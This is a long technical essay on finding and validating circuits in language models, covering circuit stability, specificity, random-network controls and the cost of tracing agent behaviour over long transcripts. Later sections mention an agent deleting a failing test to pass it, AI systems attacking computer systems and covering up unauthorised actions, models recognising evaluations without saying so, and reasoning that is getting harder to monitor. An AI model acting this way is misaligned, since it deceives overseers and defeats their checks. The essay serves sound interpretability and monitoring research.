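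Researchers can detect some of this by dividing a component's direct effect by its total effect. For layer A the ratio is 4 / 1.2, or 3.3. Kramár and colleagues computed the same ratio for neurons in Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country a city is in. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median was 0.77, so the typical neuron's total effect was larger than its direct effect.

Removing a single neuron therefore doesn't usually trigger strong self-repair, at least on that prompt. This is consistent with the 70% figure, because McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers, which leaves later layers much more to compensate for. The method also can't detect compensation for components that act only through other components, since their direct effect is already zero.

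### Consistent circuits are not specific

Li and Subramani also used the models from their comparison of EAP-IG with RelP to test whether circuits stay the same from prompt to prompt and differ from task to task. Their six tasks include addition, name completion (IOI) and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest scores. A task's circuit consists of the parts selected on at least half of its prompts.

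Reuse is the share of the parts selected on one prompt that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses, on average, when its own circuit is zeroed than when another task's circuit is zeroed. The experiment was run once with heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with single neurons.

| | Heads and whole MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
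| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are thus consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but hardly consistent. Autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried only in Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

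Ten per cent of the neurons is between 23,000 and 35,000 per prompt, so even a reuse of 3.9% leaves around a thousand in the task's circuit. Zeroing those neurons did about 51 points more damage than zeroing a random set of the same size. A small group of neurons that matter on most prompts, plus tens of thousands with tiny scores whose order changes from prompt to prompt, would produce this pattern. Reuse was also low when only the top 1% were selected, but that is still more than ten times as many neurons as the 200 in Arora and colleagues' circuits.

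For the coarser parts, whole MLPs are probably the main reason circuits aren't specific to one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs are about 4% of the parts but up to 41% of a circuit, and in the two Gemma models they make up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Seventeen parts of Llama-3.2-3B belong to the circuits for all six tasks, and these are 14 MLPs and three heads. One of the heads attends mainly to the marker that opens every text, as one of Bair and colleagues' universal heads does. Zeroing such parts would hurt performance on almost any task.

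Bair and colleagues got much more specific results by searching only attention heads and excluding the universal ones. Li and Subramani similarly zeroed only the parts in one task's circuit but not another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, zeroing the exclusive parts did at least as much damage to other tasks as to their own. Removing shared parts from a gradient ranking is therefore not enough in general to isolate a task-specific circuit, and a claim that a circuit is specific to a task needs a test on other tasks.

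### Resampling the prompts

A circuit can also change when researchers resample the prompts for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation. It first computed the effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on each prompt separately, using exact patching to rule out approximation error.

The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. An edge's effect therefore depends partly on the prompt, and EAP's gradient adds more noise.

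An average can be reliable even when an edge's effect varies between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to identify an edge with a large effect, but not to decide between two edges close to the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues then ran the whole search on 100 resampled sets of prompts for each of three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement) in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Its third column converts the index into the share of edges two circuits of equal size would have in common, and the last column shows how often a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

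| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index | Edges in common | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling from the same set | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| New sets from the same generator | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

So two searches on resampled prompts typically share about seven edges in ten. This overlap is higher than it looks from the index, but too low to discuss individual edges reliably. The circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small, so they may be even less stable in larger models.

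Resampling did more harm than new prompts, which is odd because both should reproduce the same chance variation. Some other difference between the experiments may be responsible. For example, the paraphrasing figures leave out subject–verb agreement.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. By the same conversion, two circuits with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. They acknowledge that the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could fail this test because of minor edges even if its most important ones never change.

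### Different circuits that work equally well

A method's settings can change the circuit it finds even more than the prompts do. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The versions differed in how they averaged scores over prompts and in which replacement activations they used. The circuits' sizes and their Jaccard index of 0.086 imply that they shared only three edges. Yet they reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, differing from it on 19% and 20% of prompts.

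The same comparison is less informative for IOI, because the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The results therefore don't show that IOI has several different circuits that work.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data would not single out one answer. Better estimates can reduce instability, but not non-identifiability. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of the latter that is small enough to check by hand. A network takes two bits, x and y, and has six parts:

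| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | y |
| 2 and 3 | x |
| 4 and 5 | x XOR y |
| 6 | 0 |

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six parts. Parts 2 and 3 cancel, parts 4 and 5 cancel, and the output is y.

Part 1 alone produces this output. Parts 2 and 4 together also produce it, because x XOR (x XOR y) is y. The two circuits share no parts and compute y in different ways, and neither has an unnecessary part. Part 3 can replace part 2, and part 5 can replace part 4, so there are five such circuits in all.

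Single ablations suggest yet another answer, that parts 1 to 5 are all necessary, because removing any one of them from the full network makes the output wrong for some inputs. Yet part 1 is sufficient by itself. A search that removes one part at a time would delete part 6 and then get stuck, because it could only make progress by removing parts 2 and 3 together.

A stricter test can narrow the choice by letting each part outside the circuit take its value from a different input. Part 1 then fails on its own, because parts 2 and 3 may no longer cancel. The smallest circuit that passes is now unique, but it consists of parts 1 to 5 and is five times as large. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same trade-off when adversarial masks increased a circuit from six weight parts to 150.

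### Explaining a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance. Likewise, if a researcher tested 1,024 irrelevant attention heads at the usual 5% level, about 51 would appear significant.

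*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that attribution methods have a similar problem. It reports a demonstration with a language model with random weights, which could not have learned anything about sentiment. Across 300 film reviews, some of the model's activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance.

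Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The correction doesn't help with the classifier, because a random network still passes on information about which words are in the review. The paper cites other work in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and more general causal methods also gave plausible explanations of random networks. Conmy and colleagues had similarly found that learned masks improved their objective on networks with reset weights.

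An activation-patching result on a random network is true in the sense that changing a head does change the output. But the random network shows that we can't infer "the model learned this mechanism" from "the method found a small circuit". How serious this problem is depends on the score. A random network answers word problems at chance, so ablation can't lower its accuracy, and the method of Bair and colleagues would find nothing. But the network still has some logit difference between "Ann" and "Tom", and some heads will affect that difference more than others.

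As a remedy, the paper proposes running the same analysis on a control network and reporting only results that exceed the control's. The control can have entirely random weights, one reinitialised block, or weights from an early stage of training. Each rules out a different explanation. For example, comparison with an early checkpoint tests whether a result depends on what the model learned later. When the paper applied such a test to classifiers trained on activations, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker.

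Controls don't solve the problem that several circuits can be valid explanations of the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends addressing this with more targeted interventions, and by judging an explanation on how well it predicts the results of a range of interventions chosen in advance.

### Certificates for stable circuits

According to Li and Subramani, Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests in 2024 for whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient and minimal. The tests start from a circuit that has already been found, so they don't show whether a slightly different set of prompts would have led to a different circuit.

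Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address that question. Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability p, and run the search on those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
3. Include a component if the search selected it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and exclude it if the search left it out in more than τ.
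4. Abstain on all other components, which also keeps them out of the circuit.

The guarantee comes from a short argument. Suppose that someone adds, removes or replaces r prompts. A run can change only if it keeps at least one of them, and it deletes all r with probability pʳ. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above τ, it stays above one half as long as

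> pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the settings for image models, this holds for r = 1 but not for r = 2. Guarantees that cover more edits require deleting more data. The largest guarantee that Anani and colleagues report covers 59 edits, and by the formula each run must then delete more than 98.8% of the prompts on average.

The argument shows only that most runs would still agree with the decision after the edits, which is weaker than the stated guarantee that the decision stays the same. Suppose the search always selects a component unless one particular new prompt is present. After someone adds that prompt, 60% of the runs still select the component. That is a majority but below the 95% threshold, so a second certification would abstain.

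In GPT-2 Small, the largest language model tested, certification made EAP-IG circuits much smaller at the same accuracy. The share of edges fell from 4% to 1% for greater-than and from 30% to 13% for IOI. Choosing the best p and τ for each task may have exaggerated these reductions somewhat. The 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one because they reused the model's computations.

The gains in accuracy on images are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But each circuit is for one class, such as crocodiles, and was tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. The circuits also aren't reproducing what the model does on these photographs, since they are right so much more often.

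A certificate also does not correct errors in the search. If EAP-IG misses a backup head on every subset of the prompts, the method will exclude that head with high confidence.

### Proofs about small networks

Hadad and colleagues certify the circuit's behaviour rather than the search that found it. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verification program to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. The proof covers every input within a small distance of the chosen images, including inputs nobody tested.

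They compared the certified circuits with circuits chosen by testing sample images. The certified circuits always stayed within the limit throughout the region, while the others did so in only 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits were slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they averaged 19 filters out of 72, compared with 16 for the others.

A similar proof covers the values that replace the components outside the circuit. Circuits chosen with zeros or averages as replacements passed this check 33% to 63% of the time. This confirms, at least for small image networks, that a circuit can work with one kind of ablation and fail with another.

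The main limit is computing time. Finding a certified circuit for CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for an ordinary one. The networks had between 8 and 72 components, far fewer than even a small language model has.

| Method | What it guarantees | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets, Kramár and colleagues | A limit on the effect of any single missed node, if effects roughly add | Pythia-12B |
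| Certified circuits, Anani and colleagues | Most runs of the search still agree after a few changes to the prompts | GPT-2 Small |
| Verification, Hadad and colleagues | The circuit matches the network for all inputs or replacement values in a range | Image network with 72 filters |

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

None of these guarantees means that a circuit is the smallest possible. Testing every subset to find the smallest is infeasible, but Hadad and colleagues describe what researchers can establish with fewer tests. The number of tests below is for 1,024 heads, where one test checks whether a given circuit is faithful.

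| Search | Tests at most | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About 10 | At least one part is essential to the circuit |
| Repeated passes, removing one part at a time | About 525,000 | Removing any single part breaks the circuit |
| All subsets | 2¹⁰²⁴ | No smaller circuit works |

If adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a single pass of 1,024 tests can give a stronger guarantee that no group of parts is superfluous. Ordinary tests don't have this property. In the XOR network, part 1 works alone but fails once part 2 is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that their certified tests have the property under certain conditions, including that the replacement values can come from any mixture of inputs.

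They also search for the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the full network. For example, two redundant heads form a blocking set if the model needs at least one of them. Any working circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set, so the smallest set of parts that does this is the smallest circuit.

Finding that collection is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of parts grows, but modern solvers often handle such problems well. Listing the blocking sets can be the bigger obstacle. Hadad and colleagues tried groups of up to three parts in a network with 31 neurons, at most 4,991 groups in all. A model with 1,024 heads would have about 179 million such groups, each requiring a proof that no one can yet carry out for a model of that size.

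## Obstacles in deployed systems

A coding agent may read files, run commands and write replies for hours before it does something that needs explaining, and its transcript can reach 100,000 tokens. Most experiments so far have used short prompts, scored a single next token, and run on open models whose internals the researchers could inspect on their own machines.

### A transcript of 100,000 tokens

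Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all. Counting each one once per token position gives

> 458,752 × 100,000 ≈ 46 billion neuron nodes

Storing one two-byte activation per node takes about 92 GB, which is more than the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, even before adding 16 GB for the model's weights. Patching the nodes one at a time would take about 145 years at ten passes a second, and passes over a text this long are far slower than that.

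Attribution patching reduces the billions of passes to three, but storing two activations and a gradient for every node takes about 275 GB. The backward pass also needs some intermediate values, so the total is larger.

A researcher can avoid holding all the activations in memory at once by saving only the residual stream at the start of each layer, which takes 26 GB per transcript, and recomputing the neurons one layer at a time during the backward pass. One layer's activations take 2.9 GB. After scoring a layer, the researcher keeps the highest scores and discards the rest. Developers use the same method to save memory in training, but it requires repeating the forward passes.

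Attention links are a bigger problem. Each of the 1,024 heads can connect about 5 billion pairs of tokens, which makes 5 trillion links, or 10 TB at two bytes each. Most software computes attention weights in small blocks and never stores the full set. A researcher can reduce the total to about 102 million links by looking only at the position where the agent chose its command.

Verification then takes most of the time. If each pass takes ten seconds, checking the top 1,000 nodes takes nearly three hours. Patching a node at token 90,000 changes nothing before that token, so a researcher who has saved the earlier keys and values can restart the run from there. Checks near the end of the transcript are therefore much faster than checks near the beginning.

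### Published tests and current models

The largest model in published tests varies a good deal between methods:

| Method | Largest model |
|---|---|
| Random group ablation with the Lasso | Qwen 2.5 14B |
| Learned gates on edges | CodeLlama-13B |
| Gradient estimates with exact checks | Qwen3-32B |
| Sparse weight decomposition | Qwen3.5-27B |
| Parameter decomposition with adversarial masks | A four-layer model with 67 million parameters |
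| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished |

The developers of the strongest closed models don't publish parameter counts, so the size of those models can't be compared exactly with that of Qwen3-32B. According to Cammarata, the open model Kimi K3 has parameters in the trillions, which makes it at least 30 times as large as Qwen3-32B. Just storing a trillion weights at two bytes each fills the memory of 25 H100s.

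The gap in computing time is smaller than the gap in size, because very large models usually use only a small part of the network for each token. But the tests in the table were easier than explaining an agent's behaviour, so I worry at least as much about the length and variety of real transcripts as about the number of parameters.

### Answers without a single token to score

Suppose an agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code. It could do this with several different commands and describe what it did in many ways, so no single token represents the behaviour.

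One option is to find the point in the transcript where the agent issued the command and compare the logit of the command it chose with that of a harmless one. This turns the problem back into next-token prediction, so every method in the earlier sections applies. The comparison can mislead if the agent decided on the deletion thousands of tokens earlier, because the components at the final step may only be carrying out that decision.

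Another option is to score the whole next-token distribution with KL divergence, as one version of EAP-IG does. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Patching* that this suits tasks with several acceptable answers. However, KL divergence treats every shift in probability as equally bad, so it can't distinguish a component that promotes the behaviour from one that suppresses it.

The most direct way to measure a behaviour is to sample continuations and count how often it occurs, but this takes many samples. If ablating a head lowers the rate from 10% to 5%, then 100 samples with the head and 100 without it give a standard error of 3.7 percentage points on the difference, so the drop could easily be chance. With 1,000 samples each, the standard error is 1.2 points. Testing all 1,024 heads that way would take about a million continuations. Testing 100 random groups instead would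 take about 100,000, if the group method works as well on this kind of score as it does on accuracy.

Gradients can make use of the same samples. Let b be 1 for a continuation that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't, and let b̄ be the average of b. For an activation in the text before the continuation,

> slope of the behaviour's rate ≈ average of (b − b̄) × slope of log p(continuation)

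This is a standard identity from reinforcement learning. If 10% of continuations show the behaviour, each one that does gets a weight of 0.9 and each one that doesn't gets −0.1. The estimate can be very noisy, because long continuations differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour.

Activation patching also needs a matched contrasting prompt. This is easy to write for sentences about Ann and Tom but hard to produce for an agent, because two runs diverge as soon as they differ by one token. After that, position 50,000 in one transcript no longer corresponds to position 50,000 in the other.

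For a single incident, a researcher can edit the recorded transcript instead. If an e-mail seems to have prompted the deletion, the researcher replaces it with a neutral e-mail of the same length and leaves everything else before the decision unchanged. If the decision changes, the researcher can use attribution to look for the components that carried the e-mail's influence. The result applies only to that e-mail, and the edited transcript may contain replies that no longer make sense.

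### Ranking components without contrasting prompts

Zhang and colleagues propose Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which uses paraphrases instead of contrasting prompts. They reason that rewording a prompt changes the incidental part of the gradient but not the part that reflects the task.

SCA uses gradients with respect to the weights, whereas attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations. It divides GPT-2 Small into 168 units, made up of 144 attention heads and the two weight matrices in each of 12 MLPs. It then groups them into 24 blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer. The ranking takes four steps:

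1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each. For each paraphrase, run the model and compute the gradient of the task score.
2. Average the five gradients for each example. This leaves 100 gradients with less noise from the wording.
3. In each block, find the few directions that account for at least 95% of the gradients' total squared length. The technique for this is singular value decomposition (SVD).
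4. Score each unit by multiplying two numbers. The first is the block's consistency, which measures how closely its 100 gradients point in the same direction. The second is the unit's share of the directions from step 3, divided by its number of parameters.

For example, in a block with two heads and one weight per head, two examples might give the gradients (5, 1) and (5, −1). The first head accounts for 50 of the total squared length of 52, or 96%, so SCA keeps only that head's direction. When both gradients are scaled to length 1, their average is (0.98, 0), so the consistency is 0.98. The first head scores 0.98 and the second scores 0.

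The 95% cut-off can matter a lot in such a small example. With gradients of (4, 1) and (4, −1), the first head accounts for only 94%, so SCA keeps both directions and weights them equally, and both heads score 0.97. A real block has many more directions, so whether one of them crosses the threshold should matter less.

Zhang and colleagues compared SCA with EAP, EAP-IG and the version of EAP-IG that uses KL divergence. On the six GPT-2 tasks in their main comparison, SCA ranked heads about as well as the other methods or better. On four of those tasks, it beat all three within the first ten heads. Ranking heads by the size of the raw gradient was hardly better than ranking them randomly, so most of the benefit comes from the SVD.

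On name completion (IOI), SCA's top ten heads were all among the 26 in the circuit found by hand, as were EAP-IG's. Over three random seeds, SCA averaged 9.3 out of ten. Its ranking was less accurate further down, with only 16 of its top 26 heads in the circuit. The average number of circuit heads in the top ten fell from 9.7 with two paraphrases to 8.7 with 15, although averaging over more paraphrases should reduce the noise.

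These results show that contrasting prompts aren't always necessary for a good ranking, at least in a small model. Long answers remain a problem, because the score still compares a correct next token with a wrong one. SCA also needs many examples of the same task, so it suits a recurring behaviour better than a single incident. Zhang and colleagues still used contrasting prompts to *test* the rankings, so a researcher without them would need another way to check the result, such as ablation with average values.

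The SCA experiments used only GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, where each run took a few minutes. Memory is the main difficulty with larger models. For 84 million weights, the 100 averaged gradients take 34 GB. For the roughly 7 billion attention and MLP weights in Llama-3.1-8B, they would take 2.8 TB, and for a trillion weights, 400 TB. SCA analyses each block separately, so a researcher could process Llama one layer at a time in about 90 GB, but would have to store the other layers' gradients on disk or repeat the 500 passes for every layer.

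### Experts, shared keys and rounded numbers

A mixture-of-experts layer has a router, a small network that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring few. A small change in the scores can switch which experts are used, making the output jump in a way that a gradient can't predict. Suppose a router chooses one expert, and two experts score 2.1 and 2.0. The first would add 3 to the correct answer's logit and the second would subtract 1. If patching an earlier component lowers the first score to 1.9, the token goes to the second expert and the logit falls by 4. The gradient describes only small changes with the first expert still in use, so its estimate of the patch's effect could easily be near zero.

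The second-order correction has the same problem, because curvature doesn't reveal a jump further along the path. Neurons in an unused expert also have a gradient of zero, even if the patch would bring that expert into use. The best available solution is to compare which experts the router selects on the two prompts and measure exactly what happens at tokens where the selections differ. AtP\* takes the same approach to attention weights. Group ablation avoids the problem because it reruns the whole model, including the router.

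Attention heads in newer models also share parts. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 32 heads share eight sets of keys and values, so changing one key affects four heads. A score for "the key of head 21" therefore applies to all four heads that use that key. This sharing also conflicts with SCA, which requires each weight to belong to only one unit but includes a head's value matrix in each attention unit. In Llama, four units would contain the same matrix. A researcher can deal with this by treating each shared set of keys and values as one component and giving every head its own query and output. Ablating whole heads, as Bair and colleagues did, still works because each head's output is separate.

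Deployed models often store numbers at lower precision, a practice called quantisation. Rounding the weights beforehand does little harm to attribution, since the backward pass to the activations treats the weights as constants. Rounding the activations during the run does more harm, because a function that rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, is flat almost everywhere, so its exact gradient is nearly always zero. Researchers usually avoid this problem by ignoring the rounding in the backward pass.

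Rounding can also make an exact measurement miss small effects. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. A component with a true effect of 0.05 may therefore seem to have no effect, or an effect more than twice its true size. It makes sense to compute the final scores in higher precision, run the attribution on an unrounded copy of the model, and then verify the top components on the deployed version.

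### Replaying the record

The software that runs deployed models keeps only what it needs to produce the next token. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 13 GB of keys and values for a 100,000-token transcript. The software discards neuron activations and computes no gradients.

A company can recover both by feeding the recorded tokens through a research copy of the model. Because the tokens are already known, one forward pass covers the whole transcript. The record has to include everything the model read and wrote, including tool results and any reasoning hidden from users, and the copy must have the weights the model had at the time. Small rounding differences could still change a router's decision when the scores are close. If the company also recorded the probability of each token, it can check that the replay gives about the same probabilities.

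People outside the company that developed a closed model can't trace its behaviour to internal components. They usually get only text and perhaps the probabilities of a few tokens. That is enough to attribute an output to words in the prompt, as the SPEX experiment on GPT-4o mini showed, but not to ablate an attention head.

Outside auditors who lack access to a closed model can study an open one instead. For instance, Arora and colleagues repeated Anthropic's Dallas example on Llama and found similar groups of neurons. This suggests that the mechanism is fairly general, but it doesn't show which components produce the answer in Haiku. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) similarly points out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques in Goodfire's work on neurons apply to laboratory models with unpublished architectures, though some of the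 work probably transfers. To test a claim about a particular closed model, an outside auditor needs the company either to provide access or to run experiments that the auditor has specified in advance.

### Attributions that go out of date

Companies release new models often, and researchers have to retrain learned features and weight decompositions for each one. This is a practical reason to use neurons, even where learned features give shorter explanations.

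Attributions may also not carry over from one model to another. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and heads, but Zhang and colleagues traced the greater-than task mainly to two heads in GPT-2, and to five heads and some late MLP weights in Pythia. The heads that SCA labelled as universal were in the first three layers of GPT-2 and the late layers of Pythia. The Pythia heads had no significant effect on any task in a causal test, so their label is doubtful.

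Different developers trained those two models separately on different data. Fine-tuning starts from the same weights and probably changes the components' roles much less, but it can still change which ones matter. A company could check for this by verifying the old attribution on each new version. Patching 20 heads on 100 prompts takes 2,000 runs, compared with 102,400 for every head in a model like Llama-3.1-8B. This would detect heads that have stopped mattering but miss any that have started to matter, so the company would still need to redo the gradient ranking from time to time.

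### What AI companies use

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to other ways of describing how models think, and to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring the model's activations directly could help.

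The other reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have already attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking and what in the context led to its decision. Anthropic's team has worked on several such investigations. Lindsey also reports that explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic uses monitors built on these translation tools in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

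The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, with empirical tests of progress. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites, as an influence on this decision, Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it was being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also treats interpretability as a way to strengthen other safeguards, such as monitoring.

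The best-documented example from an audit is a tool that translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods.

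This is useful evidence about what the model represented, but it isn't component attribution, because a description of an activation doesn't show which heads or neurons produced it, or whether the model would have acted differently without it. The tool is also especially hard to maintain, because it requires training two copies of each new model.

Another of Anthropic's tools, the Jacobian lens, is closer to attribution patching. It averages gradients over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which translates activations into the concepts they represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate map to each group, and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings, while still ending with one map per layer. Applying the finished maps to a new transcript takes no backward pass, so the lens is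 far more practical for monitoring than computing a new attribution for every decision. It shows what concepts are present on average, but does not identify which components matter in a particular case.

### The case for full mechanisms

Despite the change in priorities, some researchers still seek complete explanations. Cammarata reports finding similarly interpretable neurons in models up to the size of Kimi K3, and argues that researchers should therefore study the network's own neurons and circuits, using AI agents to run large numbers of experiments. OpenAI has discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this research.

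AI agents could remove one of the main obstacles, the hours a person needs to interpret a single attribution graph. But a small unexplained fraction of a large model is still many neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, for a total of about 3.3 million poles. The 2% to 4% that Cammarata could not yet explain amount to 65,000 to 130,000 poles, and nobody knows in advance whether the behaviour of interest depends on them.

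The larger disagreement is about the connections between neurons. Knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them together led an agent to delete a test, and Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to explain a choice between singular and plural verbs. Cammarata could still be right that these connections follow understandable patterns. A good test would be to have AI agents predict, from the neurons active on a long transcript, how specific ablations would change the final decision, and then run those ablations. If the predictions held up on transcripts not chosen for being easy, the case for pursuing full mechanisms would be much stronger.
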